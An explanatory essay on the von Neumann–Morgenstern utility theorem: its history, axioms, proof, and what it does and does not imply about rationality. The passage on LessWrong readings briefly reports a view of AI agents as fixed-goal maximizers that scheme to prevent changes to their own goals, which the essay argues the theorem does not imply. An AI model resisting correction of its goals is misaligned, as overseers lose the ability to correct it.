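# What the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do and do not imply about rationality

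## What the theorem is about and what is often read into it

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will happen. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated it in 1944 and published a full proof in 1947. It says that if a person's preferences over gambles meet four conditions, called the VNM axioms, then each possible result can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. Economists use the theorem to model insurers and investors, philosophers use it to defend a standard of rational choice, and some writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict how very capable machines would behave. Many of these uses need assumptions beyond those of the theorem. This is easy to miss because "rational" and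 "consequentialist" each have several meanings in this literature.

### Preferences over gambles

In a footnote to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern give the example of someone who likes tea better than coffee, and coffee better than milk. Both of these are preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, to prefer one option to another is, roughly, to find it more desirable or more choice-worthy. A preference in this sense is always a comparison, so merely liking tea is not one.

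The three drinks are the outcomes, the mutually exclusive final results the person might get. The theorem allows outcomes of any kind, including a career or a war. Suppose a waiter offers to toss a coin and bring tea on heads and milk on tails. Decision theorists call this a lottery, which is a gamble that assigns a known probability to each of several outcomes, with the probabilities summing to one. A guaranteed cup of coffee is also a lottery, in which coffee has probability one.

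The expected value of a lottery is the average of the numbers attached to its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If tea sells for £3 and milk for £1, the coin toss between them has an expected value of £2. But the drinker may not care about the prices, so predicting whether she takes the coffee or the coin toss requires numbers for how much she wants each drink. Economists call these numbers utilities, and for much of the twentieth century they doubted that the numbers meant anything.

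### From ranking to measurement

Numerical utility is much older than the theorem. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should average the logarithm of his wealth rather than the wealth itself, so that an extra pound counts for less the richer he is. Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that few economists still supported expected utility by the early 1940s. The critics of the 1920s and 1930s, known as ordinalists, held that utility could only rank options. *Utility Theory*, an essay on the Mises Institute's website, names Hicks and Allen as their leaders in the early 1930s and shares their main premise that a choice, such as picking tea over coffee, can show only which option someone prefers and not how much more she prefers it.

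If utility numbers express only a ranking, their averages cannot guide choices between gambles. The textbook chapter *Preference* gives two sets of numbers for someone who ranks tea over coffee over milk: 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 0 and −8. Both sets represent the ranking equally well. On the first set, a coin toss between tea and milk averages 2, the same as coffee. On the second, the toss averages 46 and coffee gets 0. With 10, 9 and 0, the toss averages 5 and coffee gets 9. Picking the higher average therefore gives a different result each time, although the ranking is the same. For this reason the ordinalists worked with indifference curves, lines on a graph that join the bundles of goods a consumer likes equally well, which require only a ranking.

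The ordinalists' view drew on positivism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningless if it cannot be tested. Few philosophers now accept that doctrine, but even without it, someone who assigns a utility of 5 to a cup of tea has to explain what fact about the drinker makes 5 the right number.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was to ask her about gambles. Suppose she would rather have coffee for certain than a coin toss between tea and milk. Her ranking of the three drinks did not contain this information, and they took it as a plausible basis for estimating that the step from milk up to coffee is larger than the step from coffee up to tea. One can then vary the odds. If she becomes indifferent between coffee and the gamble when the chance of tea reaches 80 per cent, coffee lies four fifths of the way from milk to tea. If milk gets 0 and tea gets 1, coffee must get 0.8.

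The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If milk had 20 and tea 70, coffee would have 60, and every comparison between lotteries would come out the same. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit place zero at different points and use degrees of different sizes, and both are good measures of temperature. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this comparison themselves. They noted that early students of heat could tell only that one body felt warmer than another, and that a proper scale came later, together with the theory. They thought it rash to declare in advance that utility could never be given such a scale.

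Von Neumann and Morgenstern were not the first to see that utility could be more than a ranking. Frank Ramsey had pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than their order. Even earlier, Vilfredo Pareto, himself an ordinalist, had noticed that utility could be given numerical values if one could compare differences in utility directly, though von Neumann and Morgenstern objected that no reproducible observation corresponded to such a comparison. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces the discussions that led to the modern notion of measurable utility from 1909 to 1944, including the whole period when ordinalism was at its height. The idea had therefore not been entirely abandoned before von Neumann and Morgenstern took it up.

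In the first edition of their book (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern listed their axioms, defended each one informally and promised to publish the proof in a journal. They ended up adding it as an appendix to the second edition (1947). The book was about games, utility was a side issue, and they called their attitude to it "mainly opportunistic". To analyze games, they assumed for most of the book that every participant wants money, but the theorem does not depend on this assumption.

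The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some function assigns each outcome a number, its utility, such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Roughly, completeness means that she can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity means that her preferences do not run in a circle. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it determines her preference. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries does not reverse her preference between them.

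The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by a formula. A person with such preferences need not know the formula or calculate anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether their axioms already assumed the formula's method of weighting utilities by their probabilities and adding them up. They conceded that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

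### Three meanings of "rational"

Textbooks often summarize the theorem as a proof that rational agents maximize expected utility. Whether that is true depends on what "rational" means, and the word has at least three meanings.

In the narrowest sense, a person is rational, or "VNM-rational", if her preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms. The axioms constrain how her preferences relate to one another but not what she wants. Someone who prefers sour milk to fresh tea is VNM-rational if she ranks all gambles between them accordingly.

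Decision theorists usually take rationality to mean choosing well given one's beliefs and desires. This is a standard for acts, and a person whose preferences satisfy the axioms can still fail it, for instance by ordering coffee out of habit when she prefers tea and it is on the menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that theorists often interpret the probabilities in the expected utility formula as a person's degrees of confidence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be known frequencies, so their theorem sets no standard for how likely she should think it is that the kitchen has run out of tea.

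Getting from the first meaning to the second takes an argument, which *Preference* sets out in four steps. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. If they do, some utility function represents them. That function is the agent's true utility function, which measures how much she actually wants things. Therefore a rational agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the second step. A critic can accept the mathematics and still reject the first step, which is a claim about what rationality requires, or the third, which is a claim about what the utility function measures. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also did not think they had a complete account of rationality. In their opening chapter they wrote that there was "no satisfactory treatment of the question of rational behavior", and they expected the answer to come from the theory of games, where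 each person's result depends on what others do.

On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, "rationality" has a more practical sense. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post there, describes instrumental rationality as "steering the future where you want it to go", so the test is success. A tea drinker who presses the button marked "milk" because she wrongly believes it dispenses tea has chosen sensibly given her belief, but she fails this test because she gets milk. A gardener who cannot say whether she prefers roses to lilies violates completeness, but she may still keep her garden alive through every winter.

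### Three meanings of "consequentialism"

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of how good their consequences are, so breaking a promise is wrong only if it makes things worse. The economist Peter Hammond used the same word for a technical condition on choices in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive decisions and chance events. In discussions of artificial intelligence, it usually means that an agent predicts how its possible acts would change the future and picks the one whose predicted effects it prefers.

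Choosing acts for their effects is different from believing that only consequences make acts right. A burglar who plans carefully does the first and may have no moral views at all, while a moral philosopher can hold the second view and still go through most of her day on habit. The statement of the theorem contains no claim about moral rightness, no decision tree and no reference to the future. Nothing in the mathematics requires an outcome to be something that happens after an act, although the word "outcome" can suggest this because it sounds like "consequence".

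### The stronger readings

*Why you must maximize expected utility* opens with the claim that anyone with a consistent direction in which they are trying to steer the future must maximize expected utility, "on pain of stupidity", then softens this in brackets to say that there are at least strong arguments for it. The reasoning is more careful than the title. It assumes that the reader already accepts Bayesianism, the view that beliefs should come in degrees that obey the laws of probability, and it treats continuity as a convenience that coherence does not require. It also relies on a premise that is not among the axioms, that a direction for steering the world should depend only on features of the world and not on who is doing the steering. The paper supports this premise with a story about two AI systems with identical preferences, one controlling the stock markets and the other the nuclear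 arsenals, which would come into conflict if each also cared which of them had the power to blow up the Earth. That may be a good reason to build machines without such concerns. But a person who cares more about keeping her own promises than about the total number of promises kept can satisfy all four axioms, so the "must" in the title depends heavily on the added premise.

In the LessWrong wiki entry *VNM Theorem*, abramdemski correctly writes that preferences satisfying the axioms must be representable as maximizing the expectation of some utility function, then adds in brackets that "rational decision making is best-average-case decision making". The addition omits "representable" and so turns a description of preferences into a description of how to decide.

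Anna Salamon goes further in the LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, where she defines a "VNM-agent" as an agent whose utility function never changes and which always takes the option with the highest expected utility. She adds "Stably. Forever." and says that only interference with its physical circuitry would change it. The theorem, however, covers preferences at a given time and doesn't imply that they will stay the same. Someone who stops liking tea overnight can satisfy the axioms both before and after the change. Salamon also applies the term to the "paperclippers" of AI folklore, machines that pursue one fixed aim, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else. She considers scheming to prevent changes to one's own goals typical of VNM-agents.

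She doesn't think that the theorem proves all this. She doubts that it shows every mind will become such an agent, and she compares it to results in physics that assume a frictionless plane. She asks in the post whether quite different kinds of minds might also be stable, and whether people and language models sometimes act like VNM-agents because they have modelled themselves on the mathematics. Her definition does show how much people now read into the label. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a comment on the post that "act exactly like VNM-agents" would be clearer as "care exclusively about what will happen in the distant future". That is probably what people on the forum mean, but nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms corresponds to it.

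Another commenter on the same page responds to a complaint that people on the forum praise the axioms but never use them to decide anything. The axioms "constrain the shape of an agent's preferences", the commenter writes, but leave open how to make decisions. The commenter compares the complaint to objecting that nobody invokes the Peano axioms, the basic rules of whole-number arithmetic, when doing their taxes. A third participant objects that this reply concedes too much, because when a decision really is a choice between lotteries with known probabilities, the agent prefers the one with the highest expected utility, and choosing any other would be odd. The objection is sound for decisions of that form, but most decisions don't start out that way. The agent must first work out what the outcomes are, and how probable each would be given each act, before the axioms apply.

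Modest readings are common on LessWrong too. *VNM expected utility theory* defends the axioms warmly, but it also lists things VNM utility is not designed for, including measuring well-being and predicting what real people in a real economy will do. In *On expected utility*, Joe Carlsmith holds that maximizing expected utility makes a person's choices consistent but gives no guidance about what is "worth it".

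Six further conclusions often travel under the theorem's name, and none of them is part of its statement:

- Reason requires everyone to satisfy the four axioms.
- Anyone who violates them is open to a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain.
- The utility that a rational agent maximizes is its own welfare, pleasure or profit.
- A rational agent judges acts only by their consequences.
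- A rational agent follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause, and not evidential decision theory, which judges it by how likely good outcomes are given that one performs it.
- A sufficiently capable agent will pursue fixed goals in the world and resist attempts to change them.

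## The four axioms and the proof that they yield a utility function

A shopper prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry. She can also compare gambles over the three fruits, such as a half chance of a banana and otherwise a cherry. There are infinitely many such gambles, and she could in principle have a preference between any two of them. If her preferences obey the four axioms, her ranking of the three fruits and a single number for the banana are enough to recover them all.

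L ≽ M means that an agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. If M ≽ L also holds, she is indifferent between them (L ~ M). If it does not, she strictly prefers L (L ≻ M). A mixture of L and M, written pL + (1 − p)M, is a gamble that gives her L with probability p and M otherwise.

### What the setting assumes before any axiom

The shopper knows the chances, as if the stallholder were spinning a wheel with marked segments and she could see how large each one is. Other theorems derive probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, but they need more axioms.

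She also cares only about the overall chances, not how many spins settle them. Suppose the stallholder tosses a coin, and she gets a cherry on tails and a second gamble on heads, with a 60 per cent chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry. Her overall chance of an apple is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the theorem treats the two-stage gamble as equivalent to a single spin with a 30 per cent chance. The textbook chapter *Preference* lists this as a fifth condition, Reduction. Many other presentations define a lottery as a list of probabilities, which makes the two gambles the same object. Either way, the framework cannot express a preference for the suspense of a second spin unless the suspense is part of the outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that one could not formulate "a specific utility of gambling" without contradiction at this level of the theory.

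Finally, there are finitely many outcomes. This guarantees a best one and a worst one, and the standard proof uses both. If the outcomes were sums of money with no upper limit, there would be no best one.

### The axioms

The four conditions apply to all lotteries L, M and N.

- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, then there is a probability p such that M ~ pL + (1 − p)N.
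- Independence: for every probability p above zero, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Completeness leaves room for the answer that she doesn't mind, and transitivity applies to indifference as well as to strict preference.

This shopper prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry. Continuity means that some gamble between an apple and a cherry is exactly as good as the banana. Here, that gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of an apple and a 40 per cent chance of a cherry.

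*Preference* states continuity differently, requiring only that some gamble between L and N is better than M and another is worse. Given the other axioms, the two versions are equivalent. As the chance of an apple rises from zero to one, the gambles start out worse than a banana and end up better. The gamble at the boundary cannot be strictly better than the banana, because then a gamble with a slightly lower chance of an apple would also be better. It cannot be strictly worse either, because then a gamble with a slightly higher chance would also be worse. She must therefore be indifferent between that gamble and the banana.

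Independence means that a part shared by two gambles doesn't affect which one the shopper prefers. Since she prefers an apple to a banana, she must also prefer a coin flip that gives her an apple on heads and a cherry on tails to one that gives her a banana on heads and a cherry on tails. If the coin lands tails, she gets the cherry whichever gamble she chose.

The "if and only if" is needed because a one-way rule would not guarantee a utility function. A second shopper might want some chance of an apple rather than a cherry but not care how large the chance is. She is indifferent between a 1 per cent chance, a 50 per cent chance and a certain apple, and prefers all of them to a certain cherry. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity as stated above, and the one-way rule that if L ≽ M, then mixing N into both preserves the ranking. Yet no utility function fits her,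 since any function that gives the apple a higher number than the cherry also gives the 50 per cent gamble a higher average than the 1 per cent gamble. The two-way rule excludes her because it carries strict preferences over to mixtures. Since she strictly prefers an apple to a cherry, she would have to prefer a certain apple to a gamble with equal chances of an apple and a cherry, but she is indifferent between them.

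### How independence came to be stated

The list of four axioms is more recent than the theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state independence explicitly in any edition of their book, and *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) reconstructs how they managed without it. What von Neumann and Morgenstern called "utilities" at first corresponded to indifference classes rather than numbers, each class containing all the lotteries that a person likes equally well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that one could mix these classes with probabilities, just as one mixes lotteries.

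That assumption contains a version of the independence axiom. The shopper's banana and her 60 per cent gamble on an apple belong to the same class. If she preferred a mixture of the banana and a cherry to a mixture of the gamble and a cherry in the same proportions, the mixture of that class with a cherry would be undefined, because the result would depend on which member one picked. Mixing classes therefore makes sense only if L ~ M implies pL + (1 − p)N ~ pM + (1 − p)N. This version of independence allows one to replace a prize with another that is equally good.

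Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the operation to adding masses. Swapping an object on a scale for another of the same mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker reply that physicists established this fact about mass by experiment, but experiments on choice under risk have not supported the corresponding claim about gambles.

The book's mathematics was correct, but its failure to state the independence axiom caused several years of confusion. Norman Dalkey explained in 1949 where the book had implicitly assumed the axiom, but hardly anyone noticed. Herman Rubin used the "if and only if" form in a working paper the same year. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the earliest explicit statements in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Neither claimed to have invented the axiom, and Fishburn and Wakker infer that Marschak's colleagues already knew that expected utility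 required it.

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had claimed in 1948 that it was enough to assume something weaker, that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. Paul Samuelson convinced Savage in 1950 that this was not enough. Savage in turn convinced Samuelson, who had hesitated to accept the independence axiom, that it was a good standard for rational choice. Savage first used an argument about betting, but Samuelson soon found a reason he liked better, that the prizes in a gamble are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also gets the right one, but the shopper never gets both the banana and the cherry from one gamble, so neither fruit can make the other more useful to her. Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the remaining confusion in 1952, and in the preface to their third edition (1953) von Neumann and Morgenstern referred to the "Samuelson-Malinvaud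 'independence axiom'".

### The proof

Completeness and transitivity allow the shopper to rank the three fruits from best to worst. If she were indifferent among all three, any function that gave them the same number would represent her preferences. Since she isn't, we can give the apple, her best outcome, a utility of 1 and the cherry, her worst, a utility of 0.

Next we show that in gambles between an apple and a cherry she always prefers the higher chance of an apple. We can represent a 30 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance on a wheel with a hundred equal segments. Both gambles give an apple on segments 1 to 25 and a cherry on segments 31 to 100. On segments 26 to 30, the 30 per cent gamble gives an apple and the 25 per cent gamble gives a cherry. She prefers apples to cherries and the rest of the wheel is the same, so by independence she prefers the 30 per cent gamble. The same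 argument works for any two chances.

Continuity implies that for every outcome x there is a probability u(x) at which she is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives her an apple with probability u(x) and a cherry otherwise. There is only one such probability, because a higher chance of an apple would make the gamble strictly better than x and a lower chance would make it strictly worse. We define the utility of x as this probability. The banana's utility is 0.6.

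The gamble from the start of the section gives the shopper a half chance of a banana and otherwise a cherry. She is indifferent between a banana and its matching gamble, so by independence she is also indifferent if the stallholder replaces the banana in the original gamble with its match. This produces the two-stage gamble described earlier, which reduces to a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry.

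In a lottery with more outcomes we make the same substitution for each of them in turn, and transitivity links the resulting indifferences together. If the lottery gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the shopper ends up with a gamble between her best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is the lottery's expected utility, which on this scale is therefore the chance of an apple in the simple gamble she finds equally good.

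Now suppose the stallholder offers her a choice between a half chance of a banana and a quarter chance of an apple, with a cherry otherwise in both cases. The first gamble is as good to her as a 0.30 chance of an apple, and the second is a 0.25 chance of an apple. She prefers higher chances of an apple, so by transitivity she prefers the first gamble. Every lottery reduces to a chance of an apple in this way, so she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

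*Preference* describes how to assign a utility to a reward that lies outside the original range. Suppose the stallholder starts selling mangoes, and the shopper is indifferent between an apple for certain and an even chance of a mango or a cherry. The apple has utility 1 and the cherry 0, so the mango must have utility 2. Suppose she also likes turnips less than cherries, and is indifferent between a cherry for certain and a 20 per cent chance of an apple and otherwise a turnip. The turnip must then have utility −0.25, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.25) = 0.

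### The converse, and how far the numbers are fixed

The proof so far derives a utility function from the axioms, and the converse is shorter to prove. Suppose someone ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some function u. Her preferences are complete because any two expected values are either equal or one is larger. They are transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive for numbers.

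To check independence, let EU(L) be the expected utility of L. Then pL + (1 − p)N has expected utility p·EU(L) + (1 − p)·EU(N), and pM + (1 − p)N has expected utility p·EU(M) + (1 − p)·EU(N). The N term is the same in both, so the comparison depends only on whether EU(L) is at least as large as EU(M).

For continuity, suppose that EU(L) is greater than EU(M) and EU(M) is greater than EU(N). The probability that makes her indifferent is the distance from N up to M as a share of the distance from N up to L:

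p = (EU(M) − EU(N)) / (EU(L) − EU(N)).

For the banana this gives (0.6 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.6, as it should. The converse shows that each of the four axioms is necessary, in the sense that no expected utility formula can exactly match the preferences of someone who violates it.

Suppose that some other function v also represents the shopper's preferences by its expected value. She is indifferent between a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an apple (otherwise a cherry), so v(banana) = 0.6 × v(apple) + 0.4 × v(cherry). The values of v for the apple and the cherry therefore determine its value for the banana. By the same reasoning, v(x) = a·u(x) + b for every outcome x, where b is v(cherry) and a is v(apple) − v(cherry), which is positive because she prefers apples to cherries. Conversely, every function of this form represents her preferences, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive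 number and adding a constant does the same to every expected value and so preserves their order.

The table shows two changes to the shopper's utilities. Rescaling them to 10u + 3 doesn't change her choice between the gambles. Squaring them keeps the fruits in the same order but reverses her preference between the gambles.

| | u | 10u + 3 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| Banana | 0.6 | 9 | 0.36 |
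| Cherry | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Half chance of a banana, otherwise a cherry | 0.30 | 6 | 0.18 |
| Quarter chance of an apple, otherwise a cherry | 0.25 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

Saying that the banana has "more than half the utility" of an apple does not describe anything about the shopper, because the banana's utility could be negative on a scale that starts at −10 for the cherry. Ratios between differences in utility do have a meaning. The difference between cherry and banana is one and a half times the difference between banana and apple on both valid scales (0.6 against 0.4, and 6 against 4).

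### Weaker assumptions and wider settings

With three outcomes, one can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the three fruits. Students often prove that equally good lotteries lie on straight, parallel lines in this triangle, and Bauch (2024) proves the general result in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*. The lines are straight because, by independence, a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either. One of the shopper's lines runs from the banana corner to the point on the opposite side that represents a 60 per cent chance of an apple. This single indifference determines all her other lines, since they have the same slope.

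Bauch uses the geometry to replace continuity with a condition about indifference. If there are three outcomes and a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, a utility function exists as long as the person is indifferent between two different lotteries. With four outcomes, the person must be indifferent among three lotteries that do not lie on one line. The new condition is weaker on its own than several standard forms of continuity, but just as strong when combined with the other axioms.

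Continuity rules out the preferences of a shopper who cares about apples above all else. She always takes the higher chance of an apple, however small the difference, and considers the chance of a banana only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but she is never indifferent between two different lotteries. She has no matching gamble for the banana, because she prefers even the smallest chance of an apple to a certain banana. The proof therefore fails at the step that uses continuity to assign the banana a number.

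Israel Herstein and John Milnor had generalized the theorem in another direction in 1953. They noticed that the proof depends only on how mixing works, whatever is being mixed. Their mixture space is any set in which every two elements x and y have a mixture for every probability p, subject to three rules. First, giving x a weight of one yields x itself. Second, the order in which the two elements are named does not matter. Third, if x and y are mixed and the result is mixed with y again, the weights on x multiply, which is the reduction of two-stage gambles in abstract form. *A note on mixture sets in decision theory* (Mongin 2001) describes these spaces as a framework for the basic questions of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory, in which sets of lotteries are one case.

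Herstein and Milnor assumed that preferences over such a space are complete and transitive and meet a continuity condition. They needed independence only for equal mixtures of indifferent elements: if x ~ y, then a half-and-half mixture of x and z is as good as a half-and-half mixture of y and z. From these assumptions they derived a utility function in which the utility of any mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Their proof does not require a best or worst outcome, so it covers an unlimited range of prizes. However, a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes cannot be built from guaranteed outcomes in a finite number of mixing steps, so extending the averaging formula to such lotteries takes additional assumptions.

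The abstract version also shows that the shopper's utilities average over probabilities because the mixtures in her axioms combine probabilities. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari applied the independence idea to an operation that combines amounts of money instead. He obtained a different theory, in which a person values money in proportion to its amount but distorts the probabilities.

### What it means to have a utility function

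The shopper's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if she has a utility function whose expected value she maximizes. The function summarizes her preferences and need not correspond to any calculation or feeling of hers. The number 0.6 means that she is indifferent between a banana and a particular gamble, and the axioms let us use that fact to work out her preferences about every other gamble at the stall.

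In his paper *Rational Preference*, the philosopher James Dreier concludes from this that it is misleading to treat decision theory as advice to maximize expected utility. If a person's preferences violate the axioms, she can't follow the advice, because there is no function whose expected value she could maximize. If they satisfy the axioms, she is already following it. Dreier recommends the norm "Attend to the Axioms!" instead.

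This is right about someone whose preferences are already settled, but most people's are not. A supermarket buyer may have clear views about simple gambles and none about a contract with eight possible results. If she accepts the axioms, she can work out utilities from the simple gambles and use them to form a preference about the contract. Decision analysts help clients in much this way, and Fishburn and Wakker observe that these methods are justified only if the independence axiom is. The formula is useful to the buyer, although Dreier could fairly answer that it helps her satisfy the completeness axiom.

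The utility function that the theorem constructs need not measure how much someone wants things. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, imagine a man called Jones with a glass of whisky in front of him. Given his beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. His preferences may still satisfy all the axioms. The theorem then yields a utility function for him, but one that fits a puritan who would rather see whisky go down the drain. Jones maximizes the expected value of that function without maximizing the satisfaction of his desires. Dreier's point therefore holds for utility as the theorem constructs it, but not for utility as a measure of desire.

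Meacham and Weisberg object that representing something in a certain way does not show that it is that way. One can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, they point out, but it is still a machine. They are mainly concerned with theorems that derive degrees of belief along with utilities, but the objection applies equally when the probabilities are known. It is a difficulty for the third step of the argument in *Preference*, the premise that the function in the theorem measures what the person actually wants.

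Meacham and Weisberg consider two ways to defend the premise. If it is a claim about psychology, it needs evidence, and there is none about how the minds of people with perfectly regular preferences would work, because real people do not have such preferences. If it is true by definition, because "utility" just means whatever number the theorem assigns, the instruction to maximize expected utility becomes empty in the way Dreier described. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the weaker claim, that people should act as if they were maximizing expected utility, only repeats the assumption that people's preferences should satisfy the axioms. This is logically correct but underrates the proof, because few people who find independence obvious would guess that, together with the other three axioms, it commits them to a single number for each outcome.

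*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* takes utilities and probabilities as given instead of constructing them from preferences. It then derives a version of the expected value rule from dominance, roughly the principle that one should prefer an option that is at least as good however things turn out and better in some cases. If utilities exist before preferences in this way, "maximize expected utility" is real advice again, but then someone has to explain where the utilities come from.

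### Rival formulas for the same choices

Even if the shopper does calculate, her choices don't show that she averages. Imagine a second customer for whom an apple is worth 1, a banana 0.36 and a cherry 0. To value a gamble, she takes the square root of each fruit's worth, averages the roots using the probabilities, and squares the result. A half chance of a banana and otherwise a cherry comes to (0.5 × 0.6)² = 0.09, and a quarter chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry comes to 0.25² = 0.0625, so she picks the first gamble, as the shopper does. She is also indifferent between a banana and a 60 per cent chance of an apple, since both come to 0.36.

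The two will agree about every gamble the stallholder could offer, because the second customer's value for a lottery is the square of its expected utility on the shopper's scale, and squaring positive numbers does not change their order. The table above showed that squaring the utilities before averaging them gives different choices, but squaring the average does not, and neither does any other operation that preserves order. The uniqueness result therefore applies only to functions whose values are averaged to give the value of a lottery. It identifies 0.6 as the banana's utility if the shopper averages, but does not establish that she does.

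In 2000, Lyle Zynda discussed a similar problem about degrees of belief. Preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit many sets of numbers that break the laws of probability, if those numbers are combined by a different rule. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda responded that only the features common to all these descriptions are real. On this view, a person can really think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it much more likely.

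Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People barely need to think before they stake a prize on two plus two being four rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. They have to think harder if the choice is between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, and the natural explanation is that those two beliefs are closer in strength. How long people take to decide might also help us distinguish the shopper from the customer who takes square roots, since we can't tell them apart by their preferences alone.

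## What completeness, continuity and independence rule out

Two people with opposite tastes can both satisfy the four axioms, but completeness, continuity and independence each exclude preferences that thoughtful people have and defend. Decision theorists have worked out what remains of the theorem when any one of these three axioms is dropped, and each weaker version still uses some form of utility.

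### Indifference and having no preference

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. She has thought hard about both and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, she loses nothing by tossing a coin. But she may instead be unable to weigh a lawyer's security against a life of music, and completeness rules that out.

A small improvement can test whether she is indifferent between law and music. If the law job paid £500 a year more, she would certainly prefer it to the same job without the raise. If she were indifferent between law and music, transitivity would then require her to prefer law with the raise to music. So if she is still undecided after the raise, she was not indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at this argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce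 published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

The improvement has to be large enough for her to notice. *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, a blog post hostile to the theory, argues that real agents measure their options imprecisely and so choose between nearly equal ones more or less at random. For that reason alone, a raise of a penny might not settle her choice. But she notices a raise of £500 and wants it, and she still can't decide.

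Suppose someone has no preference between a career in law and one in music. She prefers law with a raise to law without it, but still has no preference between law with the raise and music. Her preferences can be described as incomplete. They can also be described as complete if "likes at least as much" simply means "does not like less", since completeness is then true of everyone by definition. But on that description she violates transitivity, because she likes law at least as much as music, and music at least as much as law with the raise, yet does not like law at least as much as law with the raise. No single utility function fits her preferences on either description.

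Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Some think that one career is always better, or that the two are equal, and that she doesn't know which. John Broome thinks it can be vague which career is better, just as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ruth Chang holds that the careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo and then with a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She argues that one small step along the series cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

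This dispute is about the value of the careers, whereas the completeness axiom is about preferences. Even if law is the better career, she may neither prefer one to the other nor be indifferent between them. Completeness also fails on Chang's view, since someone who regards two careers as on a par neither prefers one nor is indifferent. The axiom is easier to defend if she simply doesn't know which career is better. She could then treat her ignorance like any other uncertainty, assign a probability to each possible difference in value, and take the average. That would give her complete preferences, provided she can say whether law is 50 or 53 per cent likely to be better for her, but someone who can't compare the careers may not be able to say that either.

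### Several utility functions in place of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness. They conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives she prefers, and wrote that dropping the axiom would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they called less satisfactory and did not develop. Aumann (1962) took up the problem in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

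Suppose the undecided woman scores her options in two ways, once for security and once for fulfilment.

| | Security | Fulfilment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with the raise | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Law | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Music | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Temporary office work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its average scores for security and fulfilment are both at least as high. She therefore prefers law with the raise to law without it, but has no preference between music and law, with or without the raise. She still has many preferences about gambles. For example, she prefers a guaranteed career in music, which scores 6 for security and 9 for fulfilment, to an even chance of law or office work, which averages 5 and 2.5.

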